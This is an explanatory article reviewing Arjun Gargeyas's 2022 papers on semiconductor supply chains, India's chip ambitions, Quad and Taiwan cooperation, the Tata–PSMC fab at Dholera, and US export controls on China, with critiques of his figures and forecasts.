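# Arjun Gargeyas on semiconductor supply chains and India's place in AI hardware

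## Who Arjun Gargeyas is and how the chip supply chain works

Arjun Gargeyas is an Indian technology-policy analyst who has written on semiconductors, quantum technology, technical standards and the diplomacy around them. Most of his work on chips dates from 2022. Governments had just learned from a shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic how few companies they relied on for chips, and India had set aside about $10 billion for a manufacturing industry it barely had. His papers deal with India's position as a country with many chip designers and almost no chip factories. He argues that no country can make chips alone, that India should gain its place in the supply chain through alliances, and that it should start with factories for older-generation chips, chips for running AI models, and chip designs open to everyone.

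### Career and writings

Gargeyas took a bachelor's degree in electronics at RV College of Engineering in Bengaluru, then worked at Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, and at Cisco, which makes networking equipment. After working briefly in technology policy, he joined the Takshashila Institution, a public-policy think tank in Bengaluru, where he was a research analyst in the High Tech Geopolitics programme from 2021 to 2022, according to its profile, *Arjun Gargeyas*. He then joined India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry), which is responsible for the country's chip subsidies, on a University of Chicago fellowship. There he helped draft India's technology proposals for its 2023 presidency of the G20.

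He went on to a master's degree in public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. According to the Belfer Center's profile of him, he was also a research assistant in a defence and emerging technology programme during his first year there. The most recent post in his public biographies is a research fellowship at the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), which works on digital development. According to DIAL's profile, he studies how data, digital public infrastructure and AI might speed up the move to clean energy. The profile is undated, but it describes the G20 work of 2023 as past and the Harvard degree as still under way, so he may well have moved on by now.

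Gargeyas sets out most of his views on chips in three papers from 2022. In February, he and Pranay Kotasthane, who heads Takshashila's work on technology and geopolitics, published *Complement to Succeed* in a volume from the Taiwan-Asia Exchange Foundation. It argues for collaboration between India and Taiwan. *An AI Hardware Ecosystem in India*, by Gargeyas, Samparna Tripathy and Anup Rajput, followed on 26 September. *India in the Era of 'Silicon Diplomacy'*, a brief he wrote alone for the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, came out in December. He was then on the Chicago fellowship, which is relevant to the brief's discussion of government policy.

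His other writings on chips and related subjects are shorter or narrower. Takshashila Institution's *Research* lists its entries without dates, seemingly from newest to oldest. That order suggests the first five below were published between February and September 2022.

- *The Semiconductor Question in the Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, with Aditya Pareek and Kotasthane.
- *A Background to India's Position in the Advanced Computing Age*, with Siddharth Bannerjee.
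- *Harnessing Trade Policy to Build India's Semiconductor Industry*, with Kotasthane.
- *The Role of Semiconductors in Military and Defence Technology*, alone, a journal article.
- *An Indian Approach to Technology Diplomacy*, alone.
- *The race for the domination of AI chips*, alone, in the newspaper *Hindustan Times*, and *An Open Tech Strategy for India*, a working draft with Apar Gupta, Bharath Reddy, Kailash Nadh, Nitin Pai, Kotasthane, Rushubh Mehta, Saurabh Chandra and Venkatesh Hariharan. Both were out by March 2023, when Upadhyaya and Kotasthane (2023), in *AI Race Must Not Overlook AI Hardware*, listed them as further reading.
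- *How the US-India iCET Can Drive New Age Technology Diplomacy*, alone, for the online magazine South Asian Voices, on the technology initiative that the two governments opened in January 2023.

### One AI chip from design to package

A chip is a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries an integrated circuit of up to billions of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia announced in March 2022, has about 80 billion. It is a useful example because it was new when Gargeyas was writing, and powerful AI chips still usually take the same route through the industry.

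Nvidia is a fabless company: it designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers decide what the chip must calculate and how data will move through it, then describe this in a language that resembles computer code. Because nobody can place 80 billion transistors by hand, electronic design automation (EDA) software translates the description into logic circuits and arranges the circuits and their wiring on the silicon. It also simulates the result so that engineers can find mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. The finished design is a set of files with the exact pattern of every layer of the chip.

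American firms lead this stage, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom. Gargeyas and colleagues point out that all the significant international chip firms have design houses in India. Even fewer firms sell EDA software, and an Indian start-up has to pay for the licences before it has anything to sell. In his December brief, Gargeyas names three American owners of these licences, Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. Their product lines still dominate, but Mentor has belonged to the German group Siemens since 2017.

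A designer may also need a licence for the chip's instruction set, the basic list of commands that software can give to a processor. Arm, a British company, charges for its instruction set, which nearly all mobile phones use. RISC-V is an alternative that anyone may use for free. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010 and is separate from OpenRISC, an older open project, although the December brief describes it as part of that project. The H100's computing cores run Nvidia's private instructions, but the chip works beside a general-purpose processor, and Arm and RISC-V compete mostly in that kind of processor.

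Nvidia then sends its files to a fab, a factory that makes chips. The H100's fab belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the surface, add thin films of material or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. The process takes months. Because the H100 is unusually large, only about sixty fit on a wafer, and some of those will have defects.

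Fabs buy their machines and chemicals from an equally small group of suppliers. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the newest chips. The Takshashila Institution's slide deck *Siliconpolitik* (2025) lists Tokyo Electron and SCREEN among Japan's strengths in equipment, and JSR and Shin-Etsu among its strengths in photoresists and other critical chemicals. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have a similarly strong position in etching, deposition and inspection equipment. Fabs also need reliable utilities. Gargeyas and colleagues list roughly 8 million gallons (about 30 million litres) of pure water a day among the things India would struggle to provide.

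The industry sorts fabs by node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The December brief links the number to the length of the transistor's gate, the part that turns the current on and off. That was roughly right until the 1990s, but node names have since become labels that each manufacturer chooses. TSMC made the H100 on a process from its 5-nanometre family and has since moved to 2 nanometres. Only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States compete at this leading edge. Many more companies, including a fast-growing group in China, make trailing-edge chips, at 28 nanometres and above, for cars, household appliances and industrial equipment. Gargeyas says Taiwan makes more than half of the world's chips.

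The last stage is assembly and testing, which Indian policy papers call ATMP and the industry calls OSAT. Workers and machines test the wafer, cut it into separate chips, discard the bad ones, and seal the rest in packages that protect them and connect them to a circuit board. For most chips, this is the least demanding stage and the one where low wages matter most. The H100 is an exception because its package holds stacks of high-speed memory millimetres from the processor, on a shared slice of silicon. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make this memory in quantity. TSMC packages the H100 itself, and its packaging lines have at times limited the supply of AI chips more than its fabs have.

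The leading specialist chip assembly and testing companies are ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China. Gargeyas's December brief instead names Foxconn and Wistron (which he spells "Winstron") as Taiwan's giants in the field. Those two are mainly electronics assemblers, which mount finished chips on boards and build servers around them. The mistake matters a little for India, because a country can attract a lot of electronics assembly, as India has with smartphones, and still package very few chips.

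The geography of the chip supply chain has changed since 2022, with new fabs in Arizona and Japan for instance, but less than one might expect given the money spent on changing it. *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem*, from the American think tank CSIS, still describes the world's chip supply chains as highly concentrated.

### Training and inference

An AI chip's requirements depend on whether it is used for training, which builds a model from data, or inference, which runs the finished model. Gargeyas and colleagues explain the difference with a self-driving car. In training, the algorithm goes through millions of images of people, cats and bicycles repeatedly and adjusts itself after each error. This takes a lot of memory and computing power and keeps the hardware at full load for long periods, but it can be done in one place, far from any car. In inference,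 the car's own computer gets one view of a shape on the road and must classify it immediately, with no time to consult a distant data centre. Speed and low power consumption matter more than capacity for this job, and every car needs its own chip.

The paper goes on to compare three sorts of hardware:

| Type | What it is | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU (graphics processing unit) | A graphics chip that now does many kinds of heavy calculation | Very high processing power | High power consumption |
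| FPGA (field-programmable gate array) | A chip that its buyer can reconfigure after installation | Flexible, with good performance per watt | Hard to program |
| ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) | A chip for one task only | Best mix of speed and power use for that task | Slowest and costliest to develop, and fixed once made |

In a 2022 paper, Gargeyas and colleagues described the hardware for training AI models as an Nvidia monopoly and the hardware for running them, known as inference hardware, as cheap and easily available. Their description of inference hardware fits cameras, cars and household devices, but it fits chatbots much less well, because large language models are too big for a small chip and mostly run in data centres, often on the same GPUs, such as the H100, that trained them. ChatGPT was released two months after the paper. The discussion of what India should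 build covers how much of the case for Indian inference chips still holds.

### India's subsidies of December 2021

All three papers came out within a year or so of India's largest attempt to enter the industry. In December 2021 the cabinet approved the Semicon India Programme, with an outlay of ₹76,000 crore (760 billion rupees, or about $10 billion at the time). Legal60's *The Road Ahead For The Indian Semiconductor Industry* lists four schemes under the programme. They covered silicon fabs; display fabs; plants for compound semiconductors (which use materials such as gallium nitride instead of plain silicon) and for assembly and testing; and chip design. A new agency, the India Semiconductor Mission, was to run the programme and deal with investors.

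The original terms favoured newer technology. The government offered to pay up to 50% of the cost of a silicon fab at 28 nanometres or below, up to 40% between 28 and 45 nanometres, up to 30% between 45 and 65, and nothing for older nodes. On 21 September 2022 the cabinet replaced this scale with 50% for every node. The AI hardware paper appeared five days later but still describes support for nodes "up to 65nm", which was the limit under the original terms.

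The Design Linked Incentive subsidised chip design. It refunded up to half of a domestic company's eligible design costs, to a limit of ₹15 crore (about $2 million) per application, and also paid 4% to 6% of sales for five years, to a limit of ₹30 crore. This can be enough for a small company to design a chip at an older node, but it would cover very little of the budget for an H100, since a leading-edge design costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Under a separate programme, Chips to Startup, the IT ministry invited universities and young companies to develop prototypes of application-specific chips and paid for the training of design engineers.

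When Gargeyas wrote, nearly all of this was still a plan. The approvals came later, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found it still unclear how much of the original money companies had taken up.

### Takshashila's case for chip design

Gargeyas's papers grew out of earlier thinking at Takshashila. Kotasthane set out part of it in *Siliconpolitik*, an April 2021 working paper for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore. Kotasthane argued that India, the United States, Japan and Australia, who make up the diplomatic grouping called the Quad, each have an advantage in a different part of the chip supply chain and so have good reason to cooperate. The title became the name of a Takshashila project on how chips are changing the balance of technological power and what India's part should be. Its contributors include Tripathy and Rajput, who wrote the AI hardware paper with Gargeyas.

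According to the project, India should not try to bring the whole supply chain home. Takshashila Institution's *Siliconpolitik* page recommends using the country's advantage in design to "occupy strategic points in the supply chain". The reasoning rests on comparative advantage, since India already has design engineers but little experience of running fabs, which cost billions. A country that supplies something others cannot easily replace also has some protection against being cut off by them.

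The fullest version is Takshashila Institution's *India's Semiconductor Ecosystem* (2021), by Tripathy, Rajput, Amol Sarin and Kotasthane. Gargeyas did not co-write it, though he cites it in his December brief. It blames India's earlier false starts in manufacturing on policies that put expensive leading-edge fabs first, and argues that the real opportunity is in trailing-edge and speciality fabs. It also warns that assembly and testing is prohibitively expensive in India without nearby fabs to supply the plants or electronics makers to buy from them. Its main recommendation is to build a world-class fabless industry that owns its designs.

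India's strength in chip design lies largely in its workforce, but many of these designers work for foreign companies, which generally own the rights to their designs. The 2021 paper acknowledges much of this when it says that weak research, the high price of intellectual property and a shortage of start-up capital have held back local design houses. Gargeyas is also modest about what India can bring to the Quad, which the December brief describes as human resources, especially in "chip design services". A firm that sells services can lose the contract to a cheaper rival abroad, and it has much less bargaining power than a firm whose chip designs other companies need.

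## Why he prefers alliances to self-sufficiency: the Quad and Taiwan

India's main asset in the chip industry is design labour, so it needs foreign factories, machines and software. In his December 2022 brief, Gargeyas treats such dependence as normal in the industry, for strong countries as well as weak ones, and concludes that India should grow through partnerships. He and Kotasthane had made much the same argument about Taiwan in February of that year.

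### The case against self-sufficiency

Gargeyas starts his argument from the fact that a handful of countries supply most of what a chip requires, from raw materials to packaging standards. He writes that even the United States, Taiwan and China concentrate on the stages they are good at and use diplomacy to cover the rest.

He concludes that national subsidies meant to achieve full self-sufficiency are futile, because they will not bring every stage of the supply chain home. He also considers them counterproductive, because a government that focuses only on its own industry gives up the chance to build an advanced supply chain with other countries, independent of China. He makes this point while discussing the Trade and Technology Council, where the United States and the European Union agreed to coordinate their chip investments to avoid outbidding each other with subsidies.

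The first conclusion is well supported, and China is the best test of it. China had the money, the political will and a huge home market. Its state chip fund raised 140 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in its first round, and a second round in 2019 was worth roughly 200 billion yuan. Yet China's chip drive "falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency", the government's target, according to the headline of the *Nikkei Asia* article that Gargeyas cites for these sums.

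The second conclusion is less well supported. Gargeyas gives no example of a domestic subsidy that displaced a joint project, and India's largest fab, discussed below, suggests that a subsidy can attract a foreign partner. Full self-sufficiency is also easy to argue against, since India's 2021 programme never promised it. Rejecting it still leaves Indian ministers with the harder question of how much to spend on each stage.

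Gargeyas wants to exclude China from the alliance for security reasons. That is defensible, but if specialisation makes the industry efficient, excluding a large producer that is also the largest customer would probably make chips more expensive than they are under today's supply chain.

### The forecast of China's market share

Gargeyas includes a forecast to show the urgency. China's chip sales grew by 30% in 2020. If they kept growing at that rate for three years while other countries' growth rates stayed the same, China's share of the world market would rise "from the current 4 percent to 17.4 percent", behind only the United States and South Korea.

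The arithmetic is wrong because three years of 30% growth would multiply sales by only about 2.2, raising a 4% share to 8.8% at most, and less if the world market also grew. The mistake is the starting figure of about 4%, which was China's share in 2015. The brief's source, a January 2022 post by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American industry's lobby group, put the share at 9% in 2020, on sales of $39.8 billion. The SIA based its 17.4% figure on those sales growing at the 2020 rate to about $116 billion in 2024.

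The forecast failed even with the right starting point. Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* cites SIA figures for 2024 that put the market at $630.5 billion, with the United States holding 50.4%, South Korea 21.1% and Europe 9.2%. That leaves 19.3% for everyone else. If China had held 17.4%, Japan, Taiwan and the remaining countries would have shared 1.9%, but the Taiwanese designer MediaTek alone had about 2.6%.

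American controls on China explain part of the shortfall. So does the AI boom, which made Nvidia's sales, and therefore the American share, much larger than expected in 2022. The SIA also attributes each chip to the company that sells it, wherever it was made, so these shares exclude much of the growth in China's contract manufacturing. The failed forecast weakens Gargeyas's case for acting quickly, but if anything it strengthens his case against self-sufficiency, because China fell far short of what he feared despite heavy subsidies.

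### What each Quad member would bring

Gargeyas calls the Quad India's "best bet" and gives each member a role. The United States would bring chip design and EDA software, Japan would supply silicon wafers and materials for fabs, Australia would supply minerals such as silica, gallium and indium, and India would contribute its design workforce.

The roles fit together, but they leave out the hardest stage, which is making the most advanced chips. In 2022 no Quad member had a contract manufacturer that could match TSMC at the leading edge. Intel was behind and made chips mostly for itself, and Japan's fabs had stopped advancing at around 40 nanometres. No member made extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines either. Australia's part is also more a prospect than a strength, because it has the ores that contain gallium but China refined nearly all of the world's supply.

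His main proposal is a Quad Semiconductor Resilience Fund. It would pay for fabs in all four countries, at leading or trailing nodes depending on local ability. Each country's fab would make chips for an emerging industry such as AI or electric vehicles. The fund would also set up centres of excellence based on each country's strength, such as manufacturing equipment in Japan, critical materials in Australia and fabless design in India. Finally, it would cover import duties on chipmaking equipment and licence fees for products such as EDA software.

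Gargeyas does not say how large the fund should be or who would pay into it. This is a serious gap, because a single trailing-edge fab in India is now expected to cost about $11 billion. The third use is also partly odd, because paying India's import duties from the fund would send the partners' money to the Indian treasury, and India could get the same result more cheaply by abolishing the duties. Licence fees are a better use, though most of that money would go to the American owners of the software.

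### What the Quad has done on chips

The Quad's leaders announced a Semiconductor Supply Chain Initiative in September 2021 to map capacity, identify vulnerabilities and make the supply of chips and their components more secure. By December 2022, Gargeyas saw only "negligible movement" on it. In September 2024, the leaders welcomed a memorandum on a contingency network through which the four governments would work together on risks to chip supply.

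On 31 October 2026 the Quad's foreign ministers, meeting in Atlanta, said they would launch a new effort to identify vulnerabilities in chip supply chains before they cause disruptions, according to Shalal's *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* (2026). *Quad Plans to Map Chip and AI Hardware Supply Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the plan also covers AI hardware. Otherwise, it is close to what the leaders had promised five years earlier.

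The Quad leaders met in Manila on 17 November, their first meeting in two years. The *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) lists a business forum, a programme to spread trusted AI in the region, and work on maritime surveillance, undersea cables and cybersecurity. It mentions "critical supply chains" but includes no chip fund, joint fab or chip programme.

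The Quad has been more ambitious about minerals than about chips. South Asian Herald's *Quad Unveils Critical Minerals Framework, Expands Cooperation Across the Indo-Pacific* (2026) reported in May 2026 that its members intended to mobilise up to $20 billion for critical minerals. EconoTimes describes this as public and private money from both existing and new initiatives, so much of it may not be new. Still, it is much closer to the scale of a resilience fund than anything the Quad has offered for chips. This is probably because all four countries want minerals from outside China and don't much mind which of them has the mine, whereas each wants fabs at home for the jobs and the security of supply. Gargeyas's fund tries to solve this by giving every member a fab, which is also why it would be so expensive.

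### Chip 4 and China's market

The brief also discusses Chip 4, a grouping that does not include India. In March 2022, news reports said that Washington had proposed this chip alliance with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. On paper it is stronger than the Quad, because it includes Samsung and TSMC. Gargeyas thinks that the four could run the industry more efficiently together, but he cautions that companies that lost the Chinese market would lose a large part of their profits. China imported $350 billion worth of chips in 2021, and the United States and South Korea were its biggest suppliers.

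The caveat was justified. South Korea had the most to lose, since Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory fabs in China, and was slow to commit. Officials from the four met by video in February 2023, but no joint programme on the scale originally reported followed in the next couple of years.

Gargeyas should have applied the same caveat to the Quad, because a supply chain independent of China is a harder goal for its members than the brief suggests. American and Japanese companies sell a great deal of chipmaking equipment to China, and Australia sells China most of its iron ore. The ministers' behaviour in Atlanta also fits his point about Chip 4. They condemned "economic coercion" through export restrictions without naming China, and the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, told reporters that the Quad was not an anti-China coalition, according to Shalal.

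### How much the world depends on Taiwan

Taiwan dominates the stage that the Quad lacks, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Gargeyas and Kotasthane write in *Complement to Succeed* that TSMC and UMC, a smaller Taiwanese manufacturer, together took over 60% of the world's revenue from contract manufacturing (making chips that other companies have designed) in 2021. In his December brief, Gargeyas restates this as over 60% of "the world's chips", but a footnote there puts Taiwan at over 50% of manufacturing output.

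Both figures are too high for chips as a whole, because many of the largest companies, including Samsung, Intel, Micron and Texas Instruments, make chips in their own fabs. In a 2021 study, the SIA and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had about 22% of the world's chipmaking capacity, but 92% of the capacity for logic chips (the kind that calculate) below 10 nanometres. A war or blockade would therefore seriously damage the supply of chips for cars and appliances, but it would stop most production of advanced processors, including nearly all AI chips. TSMC's share of contract manufacturing revenue has since grown, to about 70% in 2025.

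### The proposals for India and Taiwan

Gargeyas and Kotasthane give three reasons for the two countries to work together. The first is the rivalry between the United States and China, which makes it urgent to spread out the supply chain. The second is a shortage of capacity. Fabs were running at 100%, and manufacturers were reluctant to add lines for 8-inch wafers, the smaller size used for many older chips. The third is that 5G networks and AI will need advanced chips, below 7 nanometres.

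India would again contribute design, since many of its engineers had worked on the entire design cycle of a chip. The authors want faster visas and easier capital flows to help more Taiwanese design firms open Indian offices. They also want joint research centres for new chip architectures and compound semiconductors.

For manufacturing, they recommend specialised analog fabs at older nodes, such as 65 nanometres. Analog chips process continuous signals, such as voltage, sound or temperature, and gain little from smaller transistors, so an old process can stay useful for decades. Such a fab is cheaper than a leading-edge one and, in their view, less likely to fail. They also want India to cut tariffs on the equipment and materials fabs have to import.

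They see "a lot more promise" in assembly and testing, which costs less than a fab and needs many workers with relatively few skills. They suggest that Taiwanese specialists such as ASE and Powertech move some of this work to India. They also want Taiwan to join the Quad's chip initiative, followed by other major chip powers.

These recommendations address the second of their three reasons much better than the other two. A 65-nanometre fab in India would ease a shortage of car chips, but it would not increase the supply of chips below 7 nanometres. It would also do little to protect the world from a crisis in Taiwan, where the newest fabs are the ones that cannot be replaced. These limits don't count against building the fab, since India could not have run a leading-edge one anyway. But the fab would mainly help India learn manufacturing and secure some of its own supply, and the paper overstates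 how much it would contribute to global security.

Taiwan has not joined the Quad's initiative, and the Manila statement does not mention it. None of the four governments recognises Taiwan as a state, and Beijing treats any official grouping with Taiwan as a provocation, so official cooperation is harder than cooperation between companies. The paper does not discuss this obvious obstacle.

The advice on assembly has held up so far. In July 2026, India's prime minister opened CG Semi's assembly and testing plant in Gujarat, which the government called the third chip plant to start operating that year (Hsiao, 2026, *India launches third semiconductor plant as CG Semi begins commercial production*). The country's first big commercial fab is still about two years from production. Assembly has come to India before fabs, as the authors expected, but with less help from Taiwan. CG Semi's original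 partners were Renesas of Japan and Stars Microelectronics of Thailand.

### The Tata and Powerchip fab at Dholera

The fab closest to the one Gargeyas and Kotasthane had in mind is under construction at Dholera in Gujarat. Tata Electronics, part of one of India's largest business groups, owns it. The technology comes from Powerchip Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation (PSMC), a Taiwanese contract manufacturer far smaller than TSMC.

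The plan in 2024 was for a ₹91,000 crore (about $11 billion) fab that could process up to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Inc42's *Tata’s Dholera Plant Likely To Roll Out India’s First Chip By 2026*. PSMC's chairman, Frank Huang, said PSMC would build the fab and Tata would operate it, according to DIGITIMES's *Tata-PSMC wafer fab to produce first Indian chip by 2026*. The fab would start at 28 nanometres, with products such as microcontrollers, power-management chips and display drivers, and make its first chip by the end of 2026.

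Both the node and the date have slipped. In July 2026, TrendForce's *Tata’s India Fab Reportedly to Launch at 90nm Instead of 28nm* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the fab would at first rely mainly on a 90-nanometre process, and that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, now expected commercial operations in mid-2028. Tata replied that it had always meant to start with 55 and 90 nanometres and add 28 later. That is hard to reconcile with the annual report of its parent company, Tata Sons, for the year to March 2025, which named 28 nanometres as the starting point. PSMC's explanation that manufacturers usually transfer technology in stages, beginning with the more mature nodes, is more convincing.

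Even the new date may be optimistic. In September, Vaishnaw said the first wafer was likely in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). A new fab usually needs months of trial production after its first wafer, so commercial output by mid-2028 would leave little time for delays.

At the start of December 2026, the fab was in an advanced stage of construction, and Tata's leaders said it was on track. WebIndia123's *Global Partners line up for Tata Electronics' Dholera Fab* (2026) lists several new agreements. Fujifilm plans to invest about ₹700 crore in a materials plant nearby. Sumitomo Chemical will supply photoresists and high-purity chemicals, and two other Japanese companies, Sojitz and NRS, will work on storage and transport. Nexperia, a Dutch company that the Chinese group Wingtech bought in 2019, is preparing to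 have its MOSFETs, which are simple power switches, made at Dholera.

Much of this supports the two papers. Japan is supplying materials and Taiwan manufacturing knowledge, as they proposed, and 55 to 90 nanometres is much closer to the 65 that Gargeyas and Kotasthane recommended than to Tata's original 28. But the partnerships are commercial contracts that the Quad did not arrange, and public money probably made them attractive. India's 2021 programme promised to pay half of the project's cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *印度本土芯片梦受挫* (2026), a Chinese news article that also draws on Bloomberg. Subsidy and alliance have worked together here, whereas the December brief tends to treat them as competing approaches.

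The Dholera fab also needs more money and time than the papers imply. In the brief, Gargeyas calls a trailing-edge fab "low-investment", but $11 billion is low only by TSMC's standards. Gargeyas and Kotasthane say that companies take 1.5 to 2 years to build a fab for 12-inch wafers, the size that Dholera will use. Dholera's foundation stone was laid in March 2024, and production is due in mid-2028, more than four years later. One reason is a shortage of skilled staff. By early 2026 Tata had sent "a couple of hundred" staff to PSMC for training, and a person familiar with the effort called talent "the biggest gap", according to Outlook Business' *Tata Electronics Sends 200+ Personnel to Taiwan for PSMC Training*.

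### The risk of relying on partners

An ally that supplies something India cannot replace can also withhold it. Washington could refuse licences for software or equipment, even in a dispute unrelated to chips. Much of the evidence is in Gargeyas's own December brief, which describes how American rules can reach a company anywhere in the world that uses American technology. Partners can also lose interest. The Quad's leaders went two years without meeting, and when they did meet in Manila, Washington was preparing for high-stakes talks with China, as Open Magazine's *Trump announces 4 Quad initiatives in Manila* (2026) reported. Taiwan could also be blockaded when India needed PSMC's help.

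Gargeyas does not address this objection directly, but three of his recommendations amount to an answer. He recommends that India work with several groups at once, including the European Union, so that it does not rely too heavily on any one partner. He also wants it to support open standards and open-source hardware, such as RISC-V, so that it depends less on foreign licences. Finally, he thinks India should specialise until it becomes "an indispensable part" of the supply chain, so that cutting it off would hurt whoever did it.

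The advice to spread the risk is sound but has limits, because some of the most important inputs have only one source, whichever group India joins. Open designs help with one stage, but making the chips still requires a fab. Becoming indispensable would protect India most, but that goal is the furthest away. India's design workforce gives it some leverage, although much of that workforce is employed by foreign companies. The Indian government could make life difficult for those companies in a dispute, but doing so would drive away the investment that the whole strategy depends on.

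Self-sufficiency is no safer, because India would need the same foreign machines and software for many years while it tried to replace them, and would have fewer allies to supply them. Dholera may offer more limited protection. Once Tata's engineers have learned PSMC's processes and the equipment is in place, a partner's withdrawal would slow the fab and leave it short of spare parts, but India would keep the knowledge.

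## US export controls and India's reliance on American technology

A partner can withhold chip technology mainly through export controls, government rules that forbid the sale of certain technology abroad or require a licence for it. In 2022, Gargeyas doubted that American controls would stop China's chip industry, because earlier ones had not. He nevertheless concluded, in the AI hardware paper he co-wrote that year, that India had to side with the United States to gain access to the technology.

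### How the controls work

Governments coordinate some export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its forty-odd members keep a common list of arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Gargeyas counts more than 150 semiconductor products and 20 types of chipmaking equipment on the list. Each member writes the list into its own law and decides which sales to license. All members, including Russia, must agree to any change to the list. India joined in 2017, and China has never been a member.

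Governments that want to control exports quickly therefore act alone. Gargeyas's example is the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the Department of Commerce standing authority over dual-use exports and requires it to identify emerging technologies that matter to national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps both a list of controlled goods and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with those goods without a licence.

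These lists would be easy to avoid if they covered only goods shipped from the United States, so the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology. If Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, designs a chip and orders it from TSMC in Taiwan, the chip never enters the United States. But because TSMC makes it with American machines, the chip counts as a product of American technology under the rule, and TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. The rule dates from 1959 but became a major tool only in 2020, when BIS widened it to cover chips made for Huawei.

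In October 2022, Washington extended its chip export controls from individual companies to the whole of China. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, sorts the restrictions into four layers. Sellers of advanced AI chips need a licence for any Chinese buyer, which BIS refuses by default. A similar ban covers American machines for making advanced chips. American suppliers also need a licence to sell many key components to Chinese toolmakers. Finally, American citizens and residents need a licence to help Chinese firms make advanced chips, which stopped them from servicing machines that need maintenance every couple of days.

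Gargeyas writes that the October rules apply to any company using American technology. This was true for AI chips, but the ban on chipmaking machines at first covered only American-made ones. The US Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to machines in December 2024 and exempted countries whose policies matched its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

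Gargeyas illustrates the rule's reach with the sanctions on Russia from February 2022. He says they would stop any company in the world from exporting the listed goods to Russia if it had used American technology in any way. This is too sweeping, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted goods made in the European Union, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, which had announced similar restrictions. *Commerce Implements Sweeping Restrictions on Exports to Russia* (BIS, 2022) sets out this exemption. He also attributes to BIS a passage about the American government "claiming jurisdiction" over companies worldwide, which does not appear in the press release he cites. His description of the sanctions was close to the truth for Indian companies, though, because India was not exempt.

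### What the United States did in 2020

The brief is even less accurate about the measures of 2020. Gargeyas wrongly says that Washington imposed an embargo on American chip technology for all Chinese chip firms and that it directed ASML to halt any exports to China.

In May 2020, BIS changed the foreign direct product rule to "narrowly and strategically target" Huawei, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. In December it added SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, to the Entity List. The Department said exporters would need a licence to supply SMIC, with a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Hogan Lovells' *BIS adds 70 entities to Entity List including many in China* explains that BIS would consider all other items case by case. Even so, BIS reportedly licensed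 more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Dutch government issues ASML's export licences. Sheehan describes how Washington lobbied it in 2018 to refuse licences for the company's most advanced machines, and ASML went on selling older models to China.

Gargeyas's own figures should have made him doubt the supposed 2020 embargo. The same brief reports that China had become the largest importer of chipmaking equipment, with growth of 58% in 2021. American exports of this equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

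The mistake weakens his argument, because he bases his doubts about the October 2022 rules on "the failure of previous sanctions". Selective licensing had failed to hold back China's industry as a whole, but that is poor evidence about what a near-total ban on advanced technology would do.

### China's chip industry under the controls

As further evidence, Gargeyas notes that 19 of the world's 20 fastest-growing chip firms were Chinese. But high growth rates are easier for small companies to achieve, and a firm can grow very fast by selling older types of chips that the controls barely restrict.

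Sheehan gives a better reason for doubt. Chip designers, fabs and toolmakers improve by working together, and before October 2022 the best Chinese designers preferred TSMC while Chinese fabs preferred foreign machines. Cutting Chinese firms off from these foreign partners would force them to work with each other. Sheehan expected the controls to be devastating for one to three years, with some alternative supplies after four to ten years and great uncertainty beyond that.

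China's chip industry has survived four years of US export controls. In 2023, SMIC made a 7-nanometre-class processor for a Huawei phone without extreme-ultraviolet lithography. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* treats Huawei's recovery as proof that controls will not stop Chinese innovation in the long run. Sharma (2025), in *US–China Tech Rivalry*, describes China's drive to build an all-Chinese supply chain in response to the controls. Anulekha Nandi of the Observer Research Foundation finds that the controls accelerated Chinese investment, and that China rapidly gained market share in older chips but may still face bottlenecks in advanced ones.

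Those bottlenecks are evident in AI chip production. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Kessler had an interest in giving a low number, but Huawei's own plans were also modest. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Taiwan's TSMC had made some earlier Ascend chips, which Huawei obtained through other design firms. Chinese manufacturers also lacked the stacked high-speed memory that such chips need.

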